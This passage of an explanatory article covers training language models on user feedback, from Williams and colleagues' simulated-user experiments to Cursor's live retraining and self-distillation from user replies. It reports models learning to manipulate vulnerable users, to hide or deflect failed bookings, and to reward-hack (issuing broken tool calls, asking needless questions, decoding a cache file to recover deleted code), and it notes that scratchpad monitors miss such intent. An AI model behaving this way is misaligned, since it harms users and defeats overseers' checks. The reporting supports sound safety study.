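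The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem. The blog post gives two reasons for this.

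In therapy talk and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the ones that passed. Suppose the judge removes anything above 2 on the harm scale. Replies at 1.2 and 1.8 both pass, and gameable users prefer the second. Training then moves the model towards whatever distinguishes the second reply from the first, and the next version may produce replies at 2.5. Removing those replies from the data doesn't train the model to avoid them. By the end of the therapy runs, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation, and the model was still getting worse.

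In the tasks involving bookings and risky actions, the judge missed much of the harm, even though it could see the failed bookings and its instructions said that hiding errors was deception. It stopped the model from learning to invent confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a user wanted a film festival pass and the tool failed, the model replied that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the user discovers on arriving at the festival.

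In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk given shortly before the paper appeared, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole. Each new detector removes one form of manipulation, but the incentive remains and produces a subtler form. The booking results fit this description well. In the therapy conversations, the bad behaviour stayed obvious, so a company could also use the judge to block replies before users saw them.

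### Why standard tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran their models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's hint changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures whether the model's opinion of a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test gives the model unfinished sentences and measures how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

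| Model | Quiz sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, 100% gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests gave some warning about the first therapy model but none about the one that targeted 2% of users, because the test questions contain no notes about a gullible user and so never trigger the behaviour. On these tests, the model trained with safety data looked much safer than the original, although it still encouraged addictions. A developer who used them to choose between the models would have picked a harmful one.

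A reader of the blog post asked whether the tests would work if they included the notes on gameable users. The researchers expected this to reveal much more, and thought it would be cheap enough to repeat regularly with every user's saved memory. It would probably catch some of the harm, but a company that wrote its own test profiles would have to guess the right cue, and few testers would think to try a user's fondness for red.

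Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one extreme test, the model was told that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. It still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, once writing that the doctors were wrong. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but it does show that a monitor looking for openly stated bad intentions would miss most of these cases.

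### How much the simulation can show

The researchers acknowledge that parts of the experiment were unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, and people who take up a dangerous habit don't always enjoy it. No real users took part. Repeatedly releasing a worsening therapy chatbot to real people to collect their ratings would be costly and hard to justify ethically.

They reply that the argument needs only a few such users. Some people reward validation, some judge an answer before its consequences appear, and nobody can rate an error they cannot see. If even a small group gives ratings like these, training can teach a model to target that group. This is a good answer to the objection that most people are sensible, but a weaker one to the objection that real ratings are sparse and inconsistent. The simulated users knew what they wanted and rewarded it every time, whereas BlenderBot 3's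 users rated few messages and often disagreed with paid workers. Ratings that are rare and noisy might not be enough to teach a model whom to target, though a large service could make up for much of this by collecting more of them.

It is less clear whether the result holds for larger models. The researchers repeated the main experiment on three of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harm rose in all of them. The result is therefore not a quirk of one model, but the same team ran these tests, and the largest model is still small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models should be better at inferring a user's traits from a conversation, but they may also have more robust safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would behave better or worse.

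Evidence from real people supports the general mechanism. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, training on human ratings made models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users because the model normally knows nothing about the individual rater, while a chatbot with memory has information about its user.

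Later evidence supports parts of the result. The GPT-4o update is consistent with the link between ratings and flattery, but that model flattered people in general, and OpenAI reported no sign that it targeted a vulnerable group. Hillel and colleagues found that one user could plant false claims in a model, which supports the view that a small share of the feedback can be enough to change a model's behavior, though that user was trying to mislead the model.

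The best counter-evidence is the large drop in sycophancy that OpenAI reported after penalising it directly in GPT-5. Such a safeguard can evidently work better than the ones Williams and colleagues tried. But OpenAI's figures are averages over large groups of users, and they could have looked almost the same if 2% of users had still been flattered as often as before. The most worrying finding therefore remains untested in both GPT-4o and GPT-5. To test it, a company would have to compare how its model treats different kinds of users.

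### Changing the user instead of the answer

The simulated users stayed the same throughout, apart from the choices they made in the risky-actions setting. The chatbot learned to exploit their fixed tastes. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, and distinguish it from feedback tampering, in which a model raises its score by changing what the user wants.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyse that possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function, but Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, and let the AI's actions change θ. The same event can then earn different rewards before and after θ changes.

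In an invented example, a user who dislikes gambling talks to a chatbot once a week for ten weeks. If the chatbot gives ordinary help, the user scores each conversation +0.5, for a total of 5. If it promotes gambling, the user gives −1 in the first week, then comes to enjoy gambling and gives +1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 8. A chatbot trained to maximise these scores will promote gambling. Under the user's original preferences, all ten conversations promoting gambling would score −1, for a total of −10.

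Scoring everything by the original preferences would solve this case but cause trouble in others. A smoker who wants to carry on smoking may later be grateful to a chatbot that changed their mind, and a student's tastes ought to change during a music course. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight natural ways of defining the AI's goal and found that each may either permit undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful.

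This result is theoretical and does not show that chatbots are changing people's preferences. It does expose a weakness in relying on long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight heavily after the GPT-4o update, because a user who has come to enjoy gambling may report being satisfied for years. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which would give a model more time to influence its user, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. They expect better training methods to fix the instability.

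## Cursor: retraining a coding model on its users' reactions within hours

Cursor trains on the reactions of real users, whereas Williams and colleagues had to simulate their users. The company makes a code editor with built-in AI models, and its autocomplete model alone handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers react by keeping a suggestion, deleting it or asking again, usually without thinking about the model. In 2025 Cursor described retraining the autocomplete model on these reactions every couple of hours. By March 2026 it was doing much the same with Composer, an agent that can edit a whole project.

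### When to suggest nothing

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the autocomplete model, Tab, predicts what they will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions interrupt people's work, and sometimes even a perfect model could not predict what someone is about to type, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

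One way to do this is to add a second model that estimates whether the user will accept a suggestion and hides the unlikely ones. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) cites a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, used such a filter. It scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stop producing poor suggestions.

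Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average of −0.15. The model gets the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. A developer can move this threshold by changing the rewards. Rewards of 0.9 for acceptance and −0.1 for rejection would lower it to 10%.

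An invented example shows why Cursor did not simply maximise the acceptance rate. Suppose Tab could make 100 suggestions. The user has a 90% chance of accepting each of 10 of them, a 40% chance of accepting each of another 30, and a 10% chance of accepting each of the remaining 60.

| What Tab shows | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 27 | 27% | 2 |
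| Anything with a chance above 25% | 40 | 21 | 52.5% | 11 |
| Only the 90% suggestions | 10 | 9 | 90% | 6.5 |

The most cautious version has the highest acceptance rate, but users accept 12 fewer suggestions than they would with the 25% threshold. Tab's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor made the retrained model its default. The model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and reject at least a fifth fewer. This is a clear gain for people who dislike interruptions. The figures are weaker evidence of better code, since a programmer can accept a suggestion and rewrite it a minute later.

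### Fresh data, and a lot of it

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a method that changes the weights θ in the direction that raises the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what Tab does, and R is the reward. The update makes accepted suggestions more probable and rejected ones less probable. Because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, it has the same form as the COACH update, except that the reward comes from a programmer's key press instead of a trainer's praise.

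The average in the formula, E, is over the actions of the version being trained, so the data has to be on-policy, meaning that it comes from that version. Suppose Tab's suggestions are too long. One training step on users' rejections improves them by making them shorter. If the developer keeps training on the same log, each step uses the same rejections and shortens the suggestions further, past the length users would have liked best. The developer needs reactions to the new version to know when to stop.

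Cursor therefore has to release each version to find out how to improve it. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At Tab's average rate, users make 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

Training needs many user reactions because each one is a noisy signal of code quality. A programmer may delete good code after a change of plan, or keep bad code because they are in a hurry. Suppose users keep 80% of edits written in one style and 80.5% of edits in another. With 1,000 edits of each, chance would typically shift the difference by about 1.8 percentage points, enough to hide the half-point advantage. With a million of each, the typical shift would be less than 0.06 points.

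Few outsiders have enough users to check Cursor's results. The developers of RLinf, an open framework for reinforcement learning, tried to reproduce the method with an open-source coding assistant. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a version that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. The team had no real users, so they used a language model to score each suggestion from 0 to 10. Training on about 3,000 examples raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9. A related model more than 20 times its size scored 6.5.

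The same judge stood in for users during training and scored the final test, so the small model may have partly learned the judge's preferences. The experiment shows that this kind of training works with a consistent reward, but not how well it works with the reactions of busy programmers. The RLinf team also couldn't use a popular training method that compares several answers to the same request, because a live user sees only one.

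### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer handles larger requests than Tab. A programmer describes a bug or a new feature, and the agent searches the project, edits files and runs commands until it has a solution. Cursor trains Composer mostly in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the model attempts each coding task several times in a close copy of the real product and is rewarded for the better solutions.

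In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they added live training mainly because a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer. A model that simulates the user, like the one Williams and colleagues used, will get some things about real people wrong, and the agent will learn from those errors.

In each cycle, programmers use the current checkpoint of Composer while the editor logs how they respond to its work. Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights rather than a separate adapter for each user, so when one programmer deletes an edit Composer made, the model can change slightly for everyone else later the same day.

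Before releasing the new checkpoint, Cursor runs it through several sets of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. Half of these tasks require changing at least 181 lines of code, compared with a typical 7 to 10 lines in two well-known public benchmarks, and CursorBench's instructions are much shorter. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint through Auto, a setting that chooses a model for the user. Small declines could still pass the tests and add up over many releases.

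The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The new weights are also quick to distribute. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor sent only the weight changes after each step, a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion parameters.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values or sample sizes. If these are relative changes, and users had been keeping, for example, 80% of edits, they would now keep about 81.8%.

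The improvements are modest but useful, given that Cursor can repeat the process several times a day. As evidence, they have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o, because kept edits and satisfied users are probably close to what the training rewarded. A kept edit is still better evidence than a thumbs-up, since the programmer usually has to keep working with the code.

### Broken commands and needless questions

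Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without writing better code. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken tool calls from the training data, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose that success receives a reward of +1 and failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a proper attempt receives −0.4 on average, while a broken call receives no penalty because the training data excludes it. On a task with an 80% chance, a proper attempt averages +0.6, so training does not discourage it. Training need not have rewarded broken calls directly. It made proper attempts at hard tasks less probable, and since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, other responses, including broken calls, became more probable.

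Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem. Williams and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they discarded harmful conversations before training.

The other problem was that Composer learned to ask for clarification when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, but a question to the user could not. Like Tab's option of showing nothing, a question was worth 0, which was better than making an edit that would probably earn a negative reward.

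Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the company could not just penalise every question. But because of a quirk in the reward function, Composer kept being encouraged to ask questions, however rarely it edited code. Without a change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the decline while monitoring that rate, and changed the reward until it stabilised. They have not published the new formula.

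Composer also developed odd behaviors in simulation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one stage the terminal was the only one of its tools it used. Cursor watches for such behaviors during training and sometimes adds a reward to correct them.

### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and will object when they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

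For Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor created simulated tasks by deleting a feature from a program and asking the model to rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model sometimes recovered the answer from traces of the deleted code. In one case it decoded a leftover cache file to find the definition of a deleted function. This kind of cheating is possible only because the task is artificial. When a programmer wants a new feature, there is no deleted answer to find, and a person running the program may notice a fault that a test misses. Cursor caught these cases by using AI agents to monitor the training.

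The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves. Their examples show how easily this condition can fail. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding the evidence. Users who faced needless questions may have been annoyed too, but the reward still favoured asking. That problem was discovered only because someone was watching the editing rate.

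Users also can't object to a fault they don't notice. Suppose Composer can fix a login page with a short edit that leaves a security hole or a longer one that doesn't. If users keep 90% of the short edits and 85% of the long ones, live training will favour the short ones, and the share of edits that persist will rise. Programmers are better able to spot faults than the users in the failed-booking experiment because they can run the code, but running it once seldom reveals a security hole. If someone discovers the hole a week later, Cursor may already have replaced the model more than 30 times.

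Cursor's claim therefore holds for faults that users notice soon and that the reward records. Simulation can be better for finding other faults, because a developer can run hidden tests, repeat the same task and inspect every step without affecting anyone's software.

### When feedback takes hours

In March 2026, most interactions with Composer were short enough for users to react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to take on longer jobs in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result instead of a single edit.

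Longer tasks fit poorly with a five-hour cycle. If an agent works for ten hours, Cursor will have released about two newer versions by the time the user reacts. Cursor could release less often to keep the data on-policy, but it would lose much of the speed that makes the method attractive. In simulated training, Cursor handles a milder form of the problem by loading new weights partway through an attempt, so the later steps come from a more recent version.

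Cursor would also have fewer reactions to average. A programmer who once judged 30 edits a day might judge two finished features, so Cursor would need 15 times as many users, or 15 times as long, to collect the same number of reactions.

The hardest problem is working out which steps deserve credit or blame. TAMER's trainers rated each move shortly after it happened, but a single rating of a long task may cover hundreds of actions. Composer 2's simulated training applies the final reward to everything the model wrote during the task, so when the task succeeds, training reinforces the mistakes as well as the good decisions.

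For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise way to correct mistakes. When the model tries to use a tool that does not exist during a long task, it gets an error message and carries on, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor goes back to that point and inserts a hint into the context, such as a list of the available tools, which makes the wrong call less probable and valid ones more probable. Cursor then trains the model to produce those improved probabilities without the hint, so the correction is stored in the weights. This helps with mistakes that Cursor can identify, such as a call to a missing tool or a confusing explanation, but it helps less when nobody knows which of several hundred reasonable decisions led to a bad result.

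Tasks have since grown much longer. In September 2026 Cursor launched Projects, which keeps context over months of work and delegates tasks to thousands of subagents (Lindh, *Introducing Projects*). A user could judge the finished work long after Cursor has replaced the model that started it.

### From Composer to Grok

Live feedback probably explains only a small part of Composer's progress. On CursorBench, Composer 1 scored 38.0%, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* attributes that version's gains to 20 times as much reinforcement learning on the same underlying model. Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scored 36.0% before Cursor trained it further. Cursor credits the improvement to more training on code and to reinforcement learning in simulation. The live gains of 2% or 3% look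 more like small refinements than a new level of ability, although a change in kept edits and a benchmark score are different measures.

Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi model as Composer 2 and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In independent tests reported by DeepLearning.AI in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding ability, close behind the best results for GPT-5.5 (65) and Claude Opus 4.7 (67), at a much lower cost per task.

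Its successor was Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI on a mixture that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of them records of how developers work with agents. This is another, slower way to learn from users. The records are all off-policy, because Grok 4.5 did not exist when users produced them, so a model can learn from them how programmers work but not how users react to its own mistakes.

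SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to *Cursor is now a part of SpaceX* (Cursor, 2026). For the later Grok 4.7, Cursor weighted reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build at the end of November but kept the software that runs its agents.

### Selling the method to other companies

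Other firms now offer to retrain models on their customers' everyday use. Trajectory, founded by Ronak Malde, Michael Elabd and Arjun Karanam, announced $15 million in funding in May 2026. According to Chowdhry (2026, *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning*), the signals Trajectory learns from include corrections, retries and edits. MediaPost, a trade publication, reports that models are currently retrained weekly and that Trajectory aims to update them hourly, or even after every interaction.

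Updating after every interaction would be faster than anything Cursor has described, but it would leave no time to average out noise or test the result. It might suit a store of facts, which a company can correct one entry at a time. Updating shared weights this way would bring back the risks that led chatbot companies to keep weights fixed between releases.

In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Karanam advises companies to record everything their agents do, build tests from real use and get comfortable with open-weight models. Open weights matter because a company can retrain a model this way only if it controls the weights, as Cursor did with Kimi. The talk also covers learning from interactions without training on customers' data, a restriction many businesses would insist on.

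Noeri, a company led by the AI researchers Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, raised $110 million in November 2026. On its home page, *The plural of intelligence*, the company promises specialised models that improve from their own traffic, learning from every failure and correction. Cursor is also exploring versions of its model for particular organisations, whose code may differ from everyone else's.

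A single organisation may not produce enough feedback for rapid updates. In the earlier example, where users kept 80% of edits in one style and 80.5% in the other, a developer would need roughly 50,000 edits in each style to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. A company whose staff received 10,000 edits a week would need about ten weeks to collect that many. Larger differences can be detected with fewer edits, so a specialised model could still quickly learn a firm's most obvious habits, such as a coding style its programmers always insist on.

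## Learning from the user's next message

A company with few users can't wait for tens of thousands of kept edits, so it needs to learn more from each interaction. Users' written replies are a promising source of feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no. When the model answers "YES, water is wet," the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

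Training on a thumbs-down would make the whole answer less probable, including the "YES" the user wanted. The user's written reply shows that the problem was everything after that first word, and that the model did not follow an earlier instruction.

Replies like this are common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and added some feedback. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83%. BlenderBot 3's users, by comparison, rated only about 4% of its messages. Praise made up just 1.25% of the WildChat messages, so the feedback a developer gets from replies is mostly about failures. Praise is probably rare because satisfied people tend to leave or move on to their next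 request.

### Rewriting an answer or scoring it for one user

Reinforcement learning needs a score, but a user's next message is text. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed two methods to get around this, together called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). Both use a persona, a short description of a user's preferences that a language model writes from that user's past conversations. Personas matter because users want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones.

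In user-guided rewrites, the model revises its earlier answer based on the user's follow-up message, for example by adding details the user asked for. Training then treats the revision as better than the original. User-based rewards don't require a follow-up. The model generates 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores each one using the user's persona. Training then treats the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one.

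Both methods produce pairs of answers, so Jin and colleagues train with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method designed for pairs. It uses the same quantity d as KTO, the logarithm of how much more or less probable an answer has become, except that the model now reads the persona too. If d₊ is the value for the better answer and d₋ the value for the worse one, the loss is:

−log σ(β(d₊ − d₋))

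Before training, both values are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer doubles in probability and the worse one halves, the difference between the values is 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The persona is part of the context, so what the model learns can depend on the user.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The people in WildChat had been replying to ChatGPT, but the researchers did not want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so they had Llama write new ones. As a result, a follow-up could complain about a fault that the new answer didn't have. The researchers discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with other poor examples. Without this filtering, the gain from user-guided rewrites in tests based on users' own conversations shrank to about a tenth of its size.

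The table's first two result columns show how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original in later conversations from 100 users. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a standard test of general requests in which a language model compares each answer with a reference answer, with a correction for length.

| Training | Preferred overall | Better fit with the user's preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
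|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 38.2% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites that ignore the follow-up | 46.3% | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 52.7% | 77.0% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 61.0% | 77.9% |

Rewriting answers from scratch, without the user's follow-up, accounts for most of the improvement, 13.8 of the 19.5 points that user-guided rewrites gained overall. The follow-up adds the other 5.7 points in the tests on users' own conversations, but only half a point on AlpacaEval. Personas similarly add 8.3 points to the fit with a user's preferences but only 0.9 on AlpacaEval. Information about users seems to help mainly with those users' preferences, which is useful but narrower than it looks from the headline scores.

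Ten people also compared answers from the trained and untrained models, judging 50 turns each. They preferred answers from the model trained with user-guided rewrites 72.6% of the time, and from the one trained with user-based rewards 74.0% of the time. These results support both methods as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the follow-ups.

In another experiment, simulated users pointed out errors in 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems without giving the right answer. A typical comment was "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the solutions rewritten in response to these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, and the gains extended to science questions. A model can evidently learn from a mistake when it is told only where the mistake is. However, these users were unusually reliable because their comments came from human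 annotations of each step.

### Self-distillation: scoring the same answer twice

A model can usually correct its answer within a conversation when the user replies with a message such as "I said YES or NO only." Kleine Buening and colleagues use this ability to find which parts of the original answer the model would have avoided if its input had included the user's reply. They use neither a reward model nor a rewritten answer.

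The model first answers as usual, one token at a time. After the user replies, the same model reads the original context again with the reply added under the heading "The following is a future user message." It then calculates how probable each token of its old answer would have been with this extra information, without writing a new answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues call these probabilities the hindsight policy.

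The advantage of token i is the difference between the two log probabilities:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here o is the user's reply and y_<i stands for the tokens before token i. Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.30 without the reply in the model's input and 0.03 with it. The comma's advantage is log 0.03 − log 0.30 = −3.51 + 1.20, or about −2.3. Because the advantage is negative, training makes the comma less probable. The table gives invented probabilities for the whole answer.

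| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The comma gets most of the penalty, because the model could have stopped there. After "YES, water", the words "is wet" are the natural continuation whatever the user says next, so they get no penalty. A thumbs-down would have given all five tokens the same negative score.

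The update has the same form as the policy gradient that Cursor uses for Tab, with each token's advantage in place of the reward:

change in weights ∝ Σ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

This is also a form of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities. Here the same model plays both parts, so the method is called self-distillation. To see why the two descriptions agree, take one position in the answer and write π(v) for the original probability of token v and π_h(v) for its probability in hindsight. Distillation reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

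L = Σ π(v) · log [π(v) / π_h(v)]

With π_h held fixed, the gradient is:

∇L = Σ ∇π(v) · log [π(v) / π_h(v)] + Σ ∇π(v)

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The logarithm is the advantage with its sign reversed, and ∇π(v) equals π(v) · ∇ log π(v). This leaves:

∇L = −Σ π(v) · A(v) · ∇ log π(v)

Moving the weights to reduce L is therefore the same, on average, as the policy gradient step.

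The distillation view also shows when training should stop. Suppose that after "YES" the model writes a comma with probability 0.30 and ends its answer with probability 0.70. When it can see the user's complaint, those probabilities are 0.03 and 0.97. The divergence between the two distributions starts at 0.46, drops to 0.23 when the comma's original probability of 0.30 has fallen to 0.20, and is zero at 0.03. At that point the model behaves the same with or without the complaint, so training no longer pushes it to change. Maximising a reward has no such natural limit. The limit can move, however, because the hindsight policy comes from the same model and shifts as the weights change.

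A user reply unrelated to the answer should leave the probabilities nearly unchanged. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4. The advantages are close to zero throughout, so the model learns almost nothing from the reply.

### Results on real conversations

The researchers trained several small open models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. The conversations contained about 50,000 user replies. They also trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, on an equally large random sample of WildChat.

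| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | After selected chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest. Those from random chats are even smaller and come with a slight loss in mathematics and coding. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score in mathematics and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gained about one point on AlpacaEval.

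The data was also off-policy, since the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than Qwen3-4B. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement from self-distillation can't come from copying a better model.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They ran self-distillation on 15,000 examples from WildFB, another collection drawn from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval and from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 also got worse on both.

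The two experiments are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues used different conversations and trained an adapter, and even the untrained Qwen3-8B scored about five points lower in their AlpacaEval test. They were also proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune this one. Still, the technique improved a model in one team's experiment and made a model worse in the other's, so it is not yet dependable.

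Poor feedback may be part of the explanation. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether each reply was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, was specific, and could be acted on. Only 50.4% of replies from real users met all four criteria, compared with 97.0% from simulated users. Results with simulated users therefore probably overstate how fast a model would learn from real people.

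### Learning one person's preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether self-distillation can adapt a model to one person. Qwen3-4B summarised online posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B wrote the user's replies and judged the results. The judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The weights changed once every 16 interactions, so the first 50 interactions allowed only about three updates.

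In another run, the user's preferences flipped from concise and casual to detailed and professional after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. The researchers then gave Qwen3-8B three preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each. The model picked up each new preference and kept the earlier ones. The profiles for this kind of test described users who disliked things such as emojis or filler praise, so a model could satisfy all the preferences at once.

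These tests measure only style. The researchers told the judge to ignore factual correctness, so a summary that became shorter by dropping the main point could still win. The simulated user and the judge also had the same profile, and in the summary test they were the same model, so the trained model was in effect learning from its judge's responses.

### A profile in the prompt or in the weights

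A developer who already knows a user's preferences could describe them in the prompt instead of training the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this by giving the full profile to Qwen3-4B without training it on the user's replies. The model trained on those replies did as well, and sometimes better, without ever being given the profile.

They suggest that interaction can reveal preferences that are hard to put into a prompt. That may be true of real people, but this test can't show it, because the simulated user's preferences came from the same few words that the prompted model was given. A more likely explanation is that the prompted model followed the profile only partly. "Concise" doesn't specify how short a summary should be. A model that receives the reply "still too long" after each attempt learns how short this user wants summaries to be, and learns to keep them that short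 every time.

The prompt worked at once, needed no feedback, and could be changed by editing a sentence. Training took dozens of interactions, but it made the behaviour stronger and more consistent than the prompt did. The experiment compared training with only one prompt, a short description. A prompt with examples of summaries the user liked, or with notes added after each correction, might have done better.

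RLHI provides evidence that the two can work together. Giving the untrained Llama a persona raised its score for fitting the user's preferences only from 38.2% to 39.8%, and its overall score fell slightly. After training on user-guided rewrites, which included personas, adding one raised the same score from 54.6% to 62.5%, so the model had apparently learned to use the description. The benefit was much smaller for the model trained with user-based rewards, whose score rose from 61.0% to 62.3%. In every case, adding a persona made the model slightly worse at following the request.

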